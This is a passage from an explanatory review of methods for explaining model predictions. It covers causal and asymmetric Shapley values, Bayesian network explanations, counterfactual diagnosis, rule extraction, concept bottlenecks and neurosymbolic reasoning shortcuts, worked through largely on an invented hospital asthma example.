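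Varying inputs separately can also produce combinations that no real person could have. In Frye and colleagues' census example, it may combine "never married" with "husband". The training data contains no such person, so there is no reason to trust the model's output for one.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues want the credit to reflect how the inputs affect one another in the real world. They define v with an intervention:

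v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the average prediction f if we set the inputs in S to the patient's values and let everything downstream respond. Giving patients asthma would raise their chance of intensive care to 90%, because the hospital's admission policy would apply to them. Giving patients intensive care would not change who has asthma. So v(care) stays at 4.1%, and only v(asthma) changes:

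- v(asthma) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%
- φ(asthma) = ½ × (7.5 − 10.11) + ½ × (5 − 4.1) = −0.9 points
- φ(care) = ½ × (4.1 − 10.11) + ½ × (5 − 7.5) = −4.3 points

The credit for asthma has changed sign. We can see why by splitting it into direct and indirect effects, as Heskes and colleagues do. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when we set asthma and leave the distribution of care alone. It is 23.25 − 10.11 = +13.14 points when asthma comes first and +0.9 when it comes second, which averages to +7.0. The indirect effect is the further change when care responds to asthma. It is 7.5 − 23.25 = −15.75 points when asthma comes first and zero when it comes second, which averages to −7.9.

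The −0.9 consists of +7.0 for asthma itself and −7.9 for the care that asthma triggers. A doctor could use those two numbers. Asthma would seem hardly to matter if the doctor saw only the total, which is close to zero.

Besides data, calculating these figures requires knowing that asthma leads to intensive care and that no hidden factor causes both.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues take a different route. They average over the patients who actually have the known inputs, without any intervention, and they count only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. Asthma comes before care, so there is just one order:

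- v(asthma) = 7.5%, the average prediction for patients with asthma
- φ(asthma) = 7.5 − 10.11 = −2.6 points
- φ(care) = 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 points

Asthma now gets all the credit for the care it triggers, and care gets only what it adds for someone already known to have asthma. This version no longer requires equally informative inputs to be treated equally. Frye and colleagues consider that an advantage, because if one input completely determines another, we might want to give all the credit to the cause. They also allow the opposite order, with immediate causes first. By the same arithmetic, asthma would then get +0.7 and care −5.8.

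| Version | v(asthma) | v(care) | Credit to asthma | Credit to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.25% | 4.1% | +7.0 | −12.1 |
| Causal | 7.5% | 4.1% | −0.9 | −4.3 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 7.5% | not needed | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The asymmetric version works even with very little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people in census data earned more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict many of the later inputs.

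Asymmetric credits are somewhat unstable. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When it outputs 1, each input gets a credit of ¼. Adding an arrow of strength zero from one input to the other changes neither the data nor the model, but the asymmetric credits change to 0 and ½, while the causal credits both stay at ¼.

### Which version is faithful?

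Suppose the hospital had a simpler program that ignores asthma and predicts a risk of 4.3% for anyone in intensive care and 12.2% for anyone else. The ordinary credit for asthma would be zero, but the causal credit would be −2.5 points, because asthma still makes intensive care more likely. An engineer who relied on the causal credit to check whether the program uses asthma would wrongly conclude that it does.

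The causal values explain how facts about the patient led to this prediction, partly through events outside the computer. This is a different thing to explain, so it would be misleading to call them a better explanation. They also explain the patient's actual risk only if the statistical model estimates that risk correctly. The invented model does so by construction, but a real one may underestimate the risk of staying out of intensive care, and the causal Shapley values would then include that error.

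Heskes and colleagues give a non-medical example that favors the causal version. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The ordinary Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. The causal values credited both temperature and season, so the explanation for a cool day in October differed from the one for a mild day in December. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether people would find this more useful.

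The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) makes both causal versions easy to calculate, but the user has to supply a causal order, which may be partial. For the causal values, the user must also state which groups of inputs are confounded, meaning that a hidden common cause links them.

### How a Bayesian network explains its own inference

Shapley values treat the statistical model as a black box, but people can read the internal structure of a Bayesian network. The network is a graph in which arrows point to each variable from its parents, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If the arrows represent causes, the network is both a statistical model and a causal one, and its tables contain the kind of numbers that XPLAIN's links between calcium and digitalis lacked.

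Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) explain the predictions of a Bayesian network in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. The network predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in the first ten minutes of hospital care after an injury. Their program produces explanations with three levels of detail.

For the first level, it removes one finding at a time and recalculates the prediction. In one of their examples, a patient with six findings has a 20% probability of the condition, compared with 9.7% before any findings. Without one of the findings, the probability would be 11%, so that finding is responsible for most of the increase. Without another it would be 27%, so that one counts against the diagnosis. The program measures the size of each change with the Hellinger distance,

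D(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ]

where P and Q are the probabilities with and without the finding. The two changes come to about 0.09 and 0.06. This measure gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, so a step from 90% to 91% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The program then lowers its threshold for "significant" until at least half of the findings pass.

The second level names the unobserved variables through which the findings affect the prediction, and the third lists which findings affected each of them. For one patient, the program gave an 11% likelihood of coagulopathy, 14% higher than for an average trauma patient. The findings that raised the likelihood were at least 500 ml of fluids before arrival, a very low score for consciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. A high systolic blood pressure (168), a normal lactate and the absence of a long bone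 fracture lowered it. At the second level, the program reported that the probability of a severe tissue injury had more than tripled, to 49%, while the oxygen supply to the tissues was probably normal.

This explains the software's output fairly faithfully, since the program obtains the explanation by rerunning the same network. But "supports" here means "is evidence for". Lactate builds up when tissues are short of oxygen, so a low lactate is a good sign, but lowering it would not restore the oxygen supply. To tell causes from symptoms, a reader has to check which way the arrows in the network point.

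Removing findings one at a time can also miss important ones. If a patient has two findings and either would be enough to establish a conclusion, removing one changes nothing, so the program gives each an impact of zero. Their Shapley values would not be zero, because they also count what each finding adds when the other is unknown. Kyrimi and colleagues know about this problem and accept it for speed, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of findings.

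To test the explanations, 16 clinicians each assessed 10 real cases, first unaided and then with the prediction. They saw the prediction alone for half the cases and the prediction with its explanation for the other half. In 71% of the 160 unaided responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician had considered important. However, the program includes at least half of the findings by design, and the measure does not penalize it for adding irrelevant ones, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

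The explanation made no detectable difference to how much clinicians trusted the prediction (p = 0.82), and none of the extra information changed what they would do next. They did rate coagulopathy as more likely in patients who had it when they were given the explanation (p = 0.048). They rated 65% of the explanations as clear, though many found the third level too wordy. The study included only cases that the network got right, so it could not test whether clinicians would use an explanation to catch a mistake.

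### Diagnosis as a counterfactual

A diagnosis is an explanation, because it names the disease causing the patient's symptoms. Most diagnostic programs rank diseases by how probable they are given the findings. This is slightly different from identifying the cause, since a patient can have a disease unrelated to the current symptoms.

An invented example shows the difference. At a clinic, 50% of patients have condition A, which causes a certain symptom in 10% of cases, and 10% have condition B, which causes the same symptom in 80% of cases. The conditions occur and act independently, and nothing else causes the symptom. A patient arrives with the symptom.

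The symptom occurs in 12.6% of patients (1 − 0.95 × 0.92). By Bayes' theorem, this patient has a 68% probability of having A and a 64% probability of having B, so a program that ranks by probability puts A first. The order reverses if we rank the conditions by the probability that curing them would make the symptom disappear. Curing A works only if A caused the symptom and B did not, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.92 / 0.126 = 37%. For B, the probability is 0.08 × 0.95 / 0.126 = 60%, which makes B the better explanation.

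This measure is called the expected disablement of a disease. When there are several symptoms, it is the number of symptoms that we would expect a cure to remove. A related measure, expected sufficiency, is the number of symptoms that we would expect to remain if we removed every other cause. In the invented case, expected sufficiency is 40% for A and 63% for B, close to the expected disablement of each.

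Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, tested two algorithms on written descriptions of patients and compared their accuracy with that of 44 doctors. The algorithm that ranked diagnoses by probability placed in the top 48% of the doctors, which is about average, while the one that used counterfactual ranking placed in the top 25%.

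The preprint *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) breaks the comparison down by doctor. On the cases of one doctor who was right 77.6% of the time, ranking by probability scored 85.5% and ranking by expected disablement, a counterfactual measure, scored 91.4%. On the cases of a stronger doctor, who scored 89.0%, the two rankings scored 79.1% and 83.7%. The counterfactual ranking was about five points better than ranking by probability in both comparisons, and expected sufficiency did almost exactly as well as expected disablement. *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) later fixed errors in two tables and in the statement of competing interests, and made the data public.

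Written cases are simpler than real patients, and accuracy here means agreement with the disease that each case describes. Still, this method is unusual among causal explanation methods in having a measurable benefit, because asking the causal question made the answers more accurate as well as more satisfying.

### Learning the graph and the predictions together

In all of these examples, somebody could specify the causes and effects in advance. Zahoor, Liò and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating probabilistic trees and causal networks for clinical and epidemiological data*, try to learn the causal structure from the records. Their system, Probabilistic Causal Fusion, runs five algorithms that each produce a graph, and keeps the links that at least two of them find. It sorts the variables so that causes come before effects, builds 100 probability trees that branch on the variables in that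 order, and averages the trees' predictions. A path through a tree is much like a rule with a probability at the end.

| Dataset | What the system predicts | Accuracy | AUC | Best AUC among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, hospital records | Intensive care for more than 4 days | 73.2% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Framingham Heart Study | Coronary heart disease within 10 years | 67.0% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
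| US health survey, 2015 | Diabetes | 73.6% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Adding a causal structure therefore cost little or nothing in prediction, although none of the methods did very well. (The AUCs are probably too low for all of them. Each equals the average of the model's accuracy on positive and negative cases at a single cut-off, whereas a full AUC uses every cut-off.)

To answer a counterfactual question, the system makes a second copy of the tree. It keeps what has already happened to the patient, changes one variable, and recalculates everything that comes after it. Zahoor and colleagues describe a patient with low blood pressure and a fever, whose probability of a long stay is 72%. With a normal temperature, the probability would be 51%. They suggest that controlling the fever earlier might have shortened the stay.

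A learned graph may not be enough to support that claim. Fever is usually a sign of an infection, and a drug that lowers the temperature does not cure the infection. If the severity of the infection keeps patients in intensive care and the records don't fully capture it, the graph will show the illness's effect as an effect of the fever. Some of the system's other results are also reasons for caution. Changing high blood glucose to a normal level slightly increased patients' predicted chance of a long stay, and so did correcting high urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function.

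Zahoor and colleagues check their interventions mainly by comparing them with the medical literature. For instance, high blood pressure and smoking both raise the predicted risk of heart disease. But an ordinary statistical model would reproduce these patterns too, so agreement is weak evidence that the graph is causal. The system also displays standard SHAP values, which it calculates without using the graph. A clinician could easily see a SHAP value and a counterfactual that point in different directions for the same finding, with no indication that the two measure different things.

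### Explaining images through concepts

Some models take inputs that mean nothing individually, such as the pixels of an X-ray. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain such models using concepts that people recognise. They tested the method on celebrity photographs rather than medical images, explaining a neural network that classifies each face as young or old.

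The method adds two components to the network. One is a causal model of the concepts, in which being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The other is an image generator that can redraw a face with different concepts. To ask whether grey hair would make the network see a young-looking person as old, the method changes the hair in the causal model, works out what else would change, has the generator redraw the photograph, and runs the network on the result. The answer is a probability of sufficiency:

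P( prediction would be "old" if the concept were changed | prediction is "young" and the concept is unchanged )

Across the test images, this effect was 0.318 for adding grey hair, 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.972 for making the person old, along with everything that ageing changes. The network seems to respond mostly to age, but hair colour alone is often enough to change its output. The effect of grey hair was much stronger for men (0.580) than for women (0.181), a bias that a developer would want to find before releasing the software. By contrast, a standard heat map highlighted one man's chin as the reason for classifying him as young, but didn't show what about the chin mattered.

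These numbers depend on the generator as well as the network. Bjøru and colleagues note that their images with grey hair were poorer in quality, so some of the 0.318 may come from flaws in the images. A hospital that wanted to explain a prediction from a chest X-ray this way would need a generator that could add an enlarged heart and change nothing else, and a way to check that it had.

### What if the graph is wrong?

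All of these methods produce an explanation that looks just as precise when the causal model is wrong. In the invented hospital, suppose that asthma does not lead to intensive care, and that people are admitted because they have regular contact with a doctor, which also makes an asthma diagnosis more likely. The hospital's records could be identical. But giving someone asthma would no longer change their care, so v(asthma) would go back to 23.25%, and the causal credit for asthma would be +7.0 instead of −0.9.

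The output would not reveal the mistake, because Shapley credits always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Both explanations therefore total exactly −5.11 points. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the same problem with four causal models of two variables, which all fit the same data but do not all give the same credits. Predictive accuracy also does little to identify the right causal model. When Zahoor and colleagues rearranged the variables in their Framingham trees to resemble a clinician's idea of the causal order, the AUC fell only from 0.608 to 0.601.

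One response is sensitivity analysis, which means varying a doubtful assumption to see when the explanation changes. Let q be the probability that a patient would get intensive care if we gave them asthma. It is 0.90 if the whole association is causal and 0.27 if none of it is. Putting q into the causal formula gives

φ(asthma) = 10.4 − 12.5q and φ(care) = −15.5 + 12.5q

The credit for asthma is negative only if q is above 0.83, so even a modest hidden common cause would reverse its sign. The credit for care is negative across the whole range. A doctor can therefore rely on the statement that intensive care lowered this prediction, but not on the statement that asthma did.

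A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions it varies. Zahoor and colleagues also report one, but it changes the numbers in the network's probability tables while the graph stays fixed. It can show which numbers matter most, such as those for high blood pressure in the diabetes data, but not what would happen if the graph had left out a common cause.

Another response is to work with several candidate models. Bjøru and colleagues keep one graph but consider every set of mechanisms on it that fits the data, and report the range of answers. For young women without makeup whom a second network had classified as unattractive, the probability that makeup would change the classification lay between 0.401 and 0.442. Treating the concepts as unrelated gave 0.353, which is below that range, so in this case a rough causal model was better than none, provided that its arrows were right. The arrows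 are less certain, because a language model or one of the researchers chose many of their directions. The researchers also removed a link between age and gender that was present in the data, because they did not believe it was causal.

Zahoor and colleagues produce a graph with each of five algorithms, then merge the graphs into one before explaining anything. Merging removes links that only one algorithm found, but it also hides where the graphs differ. The merged graph still depends on the assumption that the records contain every important common cause. If that is false, all five algorithms can produce the same wrong arrow. An explanation can at least show that the graph is uncertain. For the invented hospital, the software could calculate the credits under each of two candidate graphs and display both results: −4.3 or −12.1 points for intensive care, and −0.9 or +7.0 for asthma. A doctor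 would then know that the role of asthma depends on an arrow that somebody still has to check.

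## How can rules explain a statistical prediction?

A rule can explain a prediction without a causal graph by stating conditions under which the model gives that output. Whether the rule describes how the model actually reached the output depends on how people obtained the rule. They can extract rules from a trained model, build rules into the model so that it has to use them, or prove that certain inputs guarantee the output.

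*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that use rules, logic or other symbols to explain or constrain deep neural networks. About 29% of the studies extract symbols from a trained network, 26% inject knowledge during training, and 45% combine networks and symbols in one system. Most of the explanations are rule sets or decision trees, and few of the studies tested them on people.

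### Extracting rules from a trained model

Extraction means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The simple model is usually a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about a patient and ends in a label. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs, either real records or invented ones that resemble them.
2. Run the complicated model on each input and save its output.
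3. Train a decision tree to predict those outputs, ignoring what actually happened to the patients.
4. Read each path through the tree as a rule.
5. Compare the tree's outputs with the model's on new inputs.

TREPAN, a 1995 program, produced trees of this kind. Their questions could take the form "Does the patient have at least two of these three findings?"

The comparison in step 5 gives the fidelity, which is the share of cases in which the stand-in and the model agree:

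fidelity = (number of cases with the same output) / (number of cases)

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with what really happened. In *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021) warn that without high fidelity, a seemingly good explanation is probably not an explanation of the system in question. They explain a network that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, but their formula for "fidelity" instead measures the share of a rule's evidence that another explanation program also marked as important. A high score therefore means little if that program is wrong.

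### A dangerous rule with 81% fidelity

Suppose the invented hospital's model, the one that uses both asthma and intensive care, labels a risk of 10% or more "high" and anything else "low". Someone proposes the rule "IF asthma THEN low, otherwise high" to explain the model.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Risk | Model's label | Rule's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, in intensive care | 9% | 5% | low | low |
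| Asthma, outside intensive care | 1% | 30% | high | low |
| No asthma, in intensive care | 18% | 4% | low | high |
| No asthma, outside intensive care | 72% | 12% | high | high |

The rule's labels match the model's for 9% + 72% = 81% of patients, only slightly more than the 73% that would match if everybody were labelled "high". No other rule that uses only asthma matches more patients, so an extraction program that had only the patients' medical histories would produce this one.

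The rule is dangerous because it labels asthmatics outside intensive care "low", although 30% of them die. This mistake barely changes the average, since these patients make up only 1% of the total. Checking each half of the rule separately doesn't help much either, because the dangerous half, "IF asthma THEN low", agrees with the model for 90% of asthmatics, while the harmless half agrees for only 80% of the other patients.

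Fidelity also depends on which patients we count. If all four groups were the same size, fidelity would be 50%. If the hospital closed its intensive care unit, fidelity would rise to 90%, because the rule would be wrong about every asthmatic and no one else.

A perfect score wouldn't make the rule safe. The simpler model that uses only asthma predicts 7.5% for asthmatics and 10.4% for everyone else, so the same rule matches its labels for every patient. The rule explains that model completely faithfully, but nobody should use the model to choose patients for home treatment.

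### ReasonX

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) is a tool for questioning a model through a decision tree. It treats each path through the tree as a set of linear equations and inequalities. Users can add their own conditions in the same form, and a solver finds what satisfies all of them.

This lets a user ask about a partly described case. In one example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 °C, the tool can show that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

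The tree can be the model itself or a stand-in for another model. State and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, to predict whether people in census data earn more than $50,000. A stand-in tree with at most three questions per path had a fidelity of 92.1%, and allowing five questions raised this to 94.8%. On German credit data, a three-question tree reached only 76.7%.

They also trained an ordinary decision tree on the census data and compared its rule with the XGBoost rule for one person whom both models correctly placed in the higher income group. Both rules included a capital gain above about 7,000, but the ordinary tree's rule also included age, while the XGBoost rule included education. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show which features a model used.

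ReasonX can also find which changes to the input would change the model's output. Users can rule out pointless answers by requiring, for example, that age doesn't fall and race stays the same. State and colleagues call these explanations "contrastive" to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in the causal sense. In the invented hospital, the contrastive explanation for an asthmatic in intensive care is the same patient outside it, whom the model labels "high". This explanation describes only a change in the model's input, so users need the causal model to work out whether the patient's real risk would change too.

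Contrastive explanations can also go out of date. State and colleagues trained separate trees on two halves of the census data, to imitate a model before and after retraining. For a 61-year-old, the lowest capital gain that would change the prediction rose from about 5,096 to 5,119. Someone who had aimed for 5,100 based on the explanation of the old model would have fallen just short under the new one.

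State and colleagues compared ReasonX with Anchors, a program that searches for a rule by repeatedly querying the model about variations of a case. They used both to explain predictions for 100 people, asking for rules with at least 95% confidence. Anchors found a rule for everyone, with an average precision of 93.0%. ReasonX, using the three-question tree, found one for only 70% of the people, with a precision of 97.9%. Some of this advantage probably comes from skipping difficult cases, since ReasonX gives no rule when its tree's prediction differs from the model's or is not confident enough. A doctor may well be better off with no explanation than a wrong one, but State and colleagues tested ReasonX on income and credit data and left studies with users to future work.

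### Liver transplants in words

If the model is already a decision tree, its rules are exact and only need to be made readable. In *Explainable Machine Learning for liver transplantation*, Cabalar, Muñiz and colleagues (2021) trained a tree on 258 transplants from a hospital in A Coruña, Spain. The tree uses seven facts about the patient and the donor to predict whether the patient will survive for five years.

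A program then translated the tree into answer set programming, a way of writing rules so that a solver can work out what follows from them. One simplified rule in the paper is that a transplant may fail if the patient has hepatitis C and the donor had a stroke. Each rule has a short text attached, and a tool called xclingo prints the texts of the rules that led to a conclusion.

Cabalar and colleagues tried two translations. One has a rule for every branch of the tree, so its explanations follow the tree's questions in order. For patient 14, it printed eight conditions, three of them about AFP, a protein that can indicate liver cancer: above 509, at most 635 and at most 1,244. The other translation has one rule for each complete path and merges repeated conditions. It gave six reasons for the same bad forecast:

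- The patient has hepatitis C.
- The patient does not have high blood pressure.
- The patient has not had abdominal surgery.
- The patient's AFP is between 509 and 635.
- The donor had a stroke.
- The donor's liver scores at most 50 for small fat droplets.

Swartout's objection to prewritten sentences matters less here, because a program generates both the rules and their texts from the tree.

The tree did use these conditions to make its prediction, but they may not be a good basis for one. The tree was right for 78.9% of patients, while predicting the more common outcome for everyone would have been right for 76%. Its kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.312. It learned from about 190 transplants, so a path with a range as narrow as 509 to 635 is probably based on very few patients, which readers can't tell from the explanation's wording. Cabalar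 and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the explanations, which might help.

### Concept bottlenecks

Rules about medical images also need recognisable concepts, such as "enlarged heart". A concept bottleneck model predicts these concepts from the image, then uses them to predict the diagnosis. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) credits the idea to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. A doctor can check the predicted concepts against the image, correct a mistake and see whether the diagnosis changes.

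*TRACE* (2026) uses a bottleneck to judge from two MRI scans how a brain tumour is responding to treatment. One network predicts some concepts from the scans, and fixed rules calculate others from those. A final network uses the concepts and clinical data, but not the scans themselves, to choose one of four categories, from complete response to progressive disease. If someone corrects a predicted concept, the rules also update everything they calculate from it.

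However, the final network receives a list of numbers for each concept, not just a yes or no. *TRACE* warns that these numbers may carry extra information about the image. For instance, the numbers for "new lesion" might also reflect which scanner the hospital used. The scanner could then affect the diagnosis without the doctor knowing, since the doctor would see only the concept's name and value.

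Bottlenecks also need doctors to label the concepts in many training images. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) reduce this work for images of breast and lung tumours by combining labels from a limited number of patients with prior knowledge of how concepts relate to diagnoses. Using this knowledge to set the starting weights between concepts and diagnosis helped most. General-purpose models that process both images and text were not reliable enough to supply the detailed labels.

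*AnyBottle* (2026) avoids manual labels by training a bottleneck to imitate an existing model and using an automated agent to name the concepts. The paper warns that if the existing model relies on a misleading pattern, a faithful bottleneck may reproduce the pattern without revealing it. A list of medical concepts could then make a bad model look trustworthy.

The rules between concepts and diagnosis can also come from data. For each training image, the method in *NeRD* (2026) starts from the known diagnosis, selects rules for that diagnosis that apply to the image, and simplifies them. It also uses mutual exclusions between concepts. For example, if the pigment network of a skin lesion must be absent, typical or atypical, and the rules exclude the last two, the method infers that the network is absent. The result is a compact medical argument, but the program constructs it from the known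 diagnosis.

### Joining a neural network to a logic program

Experts can also write the rules themselves and let a neural network supply the facts. DeepProbLog, a programming language for such systems, handles uncertainty about those facts by adding up probabilities:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × [1 if c and y together satisfy the rules, otherwise 0]

Here x is the image, y is a possible output, and the sum runs over every combination c of facts. The formula applies as written if the rules allow exactly one output for each combination.

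Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose that the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and treats them as independent. Three combinations require the car to stop:

- red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
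- both: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

The probability of stopping is therefore 0.92, and the red light is most of the explanation. Because the rules are part of the calculation, any output that breaks them gets a probability of zero.

Another method, the semantic loss, uses the rules only during training, as a penalty when the network's outputs violate them. The finished network runs without the rules, so it can still break them on new inputs, and it contains no explicit rules to inspect. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) consider being able to inspect the rules an advantage of keeping them explicit. They add that an explanation from explicit rules is faithful to the logical step but doesn't explain how the network arrived at its facts.

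The rules can also come from a causal model. Weitkämper, Avila and colleagues (2026), in *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information*, build such a model for stroke detection, where privacy makes patient data hard to obtain. They take statistics from the medical literature and fill the gaps with the probabilities that add the fewest assumptions. They then convert the model into a DeepProbLog program for diagnosis, which can include a neural network that analyses images of the patient.

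### A medical imaging system from 2026

XAI-MeD combines expert knowledge with neural networks for tasks such as grading diabetic eye disease and finding where in the brain epileptic seizures begin. Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *XAI-MeD*, give it two branches. One is a neural network that learns from the images. The other uses statements from experts, such as "there are haemorrhages in the retina". For each statement i, the program calculates how far the image satisfies it, sᵢ, and combines the results with learned weights:

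S = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

An algorithm then chooses which classifiers to use, favouring those that separate rare conditions well. Finally, the language model GPT-4 receives the diagnosis and the expert features and writes an explanation.

Urooj and colleagues report a 6% improvement on data from new sources and a 10% improvement in F1 for rare classes. F1 combines the share of real cases that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper gives the number of datasets as six in one place and ten in another. Rules seem especially useful for rare conditions, because an expert can describe a condition that rarely appears in a network's training data.

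These results measure only the diagnoses, and the explanations could mislead for two reasons. First, a weighted sum can be high even when a rule is not satisfied. If a rule requires two findings, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, a patient with only the first still scores 0.8 out of 1. Second, when the algorithm relies on the neural network for a patient, GPT-4 still receives the expert features, so it could write a medically sensible explanation from findings that played no part in the diagnosis.

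### Right rule, wrong meaning

Developers often train these systems only on the final answers, because labelling every fact is expensive. The network can then use the symbols in any way that produces the right answers, so "red light" may not mean a red light, even though the people who wrote the rule expect it to. A system takes what Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut when its outputs are accurate and obey the rules but it has learned the wrong meanings for its symbols.

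The self-driving car can treat pedestrians as red lights, for example, since it has to stop for both. It would still drive correctly, but when it stopped for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights when there are no pedestrians. The vehicle would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

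Suppose that a network learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could satisfy both by reading every digit correctly, or by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out any incorrect reading. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 3, 4 and 2.

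The same thing could happen with chest X-rays. Suppose a system has the rule "IF the lung has collapsed OR there is fluid around it THEN urgent" and is trained only on whether each case was urgent. It might swap the two findings and still get every decision about urgency right. But its explanation would lead a doctor to look for air where there is fluid.

### Counting and detecting shortcuts

We can count the possible shortcuts before training the network. A patient can have neither finding, only a collapsed lung, only fluid, or both. To get every case right, the network must recognise "neither" correctly, but it can label each of the other three combinations as any of those three, because all of them are urgent. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible labellings, of which one is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

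If the training data recorded which of the four combinations each patient had, there would be no shortcuts. More X-rays labelled only "urgent" or "not urgent" wouldn't help, since all 27 assignments would fit even a million of them equally well.

The number of assignments to check grows quickly, from 4⁴ = 256 for two yes-or-no findings to 8⁸, or about 17 million, for three. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the rules allow exactly one assignment. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries, meaning that the rules treat different symbols alike, as the X-ray rule does with its two findings. Marconato and colleagues report that a check based on answer set programming can certify that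 a set of rules has no shortcuts.

These checks show which mistakes are possible. The best way to find out whether a trained network has made one is to have people label the findings in a sample of images and compare their labels with the network's. For the X-ray system, a radiologist would mark collapsed lungs and fluid separately, and a swap would be obvious after a few dozen cases.

Without such labels, developers can train several networks and compare their findings. If one network reports a collapsed lung and another reports fluid in the same image, at least one has learned the wrong meaning. Agreement is less conclusive, because all of the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

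Labelled findings also help during training, but a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. In Marconato and colleagues' overview, training with labelled findings prevented all shortcuts in arithmetic and logic puzzles but not in a driving task based on real images. Another option is to add rules that break the symmetry, for instance that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports large improvements, including on the driving task, from giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept to compare new images with. However, Marconato and colleagues list this approach as not preventing all shortcuts in that task.

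### Proving which inputs guarantee the output

An extracted rule usually has exceptions. A logically sufficient explanation has none, because it is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the definition in symbols. For a model κ that gives output c to a patient with values v, a set of inputs E is sufficient if

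for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then κ(x) = c

The set must also be minimal, so that removing any input from it would break the guarantee. A program can find one as follows:

1. Start with all the patient's values.
2. Drop one value and have a solver look for any possible patient who matches the remaining values but gets a different output.
3. If there is no such patient, leave the value out. Otherwise, put it back.
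4. Repeat for every other value.

The invented hospital's model labels an asthmatic in intensive care "low". If we drop asthma from the explanation, only "in intensive care" remains. Patients there have a risk of 5% with asthma and 4% without, so all of them get "low", and asthma can stay out. If we also drop intensive care, the explanation would cover asthmatics outside it, whose risk of 30% isn't labelled "low", so we have to put it back. The explanation is therefore "in intensive care", which guarantees the output "low" on its own.

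This proof is exact, while the asthma rule had a fidelity of only 81%. But it doesn't show who needs intensive care. A doctor who moved the patient to an ordinary ward because the risk was "low" would remove the condition that guaranteed that label. Asthma makes such a move especially dangerous, but asthma does not appear in the proof because it doesn't change the label for a patient in intensive care.

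The explanation also depends on where we draw the line between "low" and "high". If 5% or more counted as "high", the same patient, with the same predicted risk, would be "high", and the sufficient explanation would be "has asthma". With a line at 15%, a patient who is in intensive care and doesn't have asthma would have two minimal explanations, since either fact alone would guarantee "low". A program that displayed only one would leave out an equally good reason.

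"Every possible input" also includes combinations of values that no real patient has, so an explanation may contain extra inputs just to exclude them. For neural networks, proving that an explanation holds for every possible input can also take too long. Paul and colleagues therefore allow a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs close to the actual one.

They also make the proofs easier by splitting a hybrid system into its parts. In one example, a network reads six handwritten binary digits, and a rule compares the two numbers they form, 000 and 101. To explain why the first number is not greater, the program starts with the rule. The leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second at least 4. The program then works out which pixels guarantee that the network reads those two digits as it did, and it can ignore the other four images. The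 method requires the network to read each image independently.

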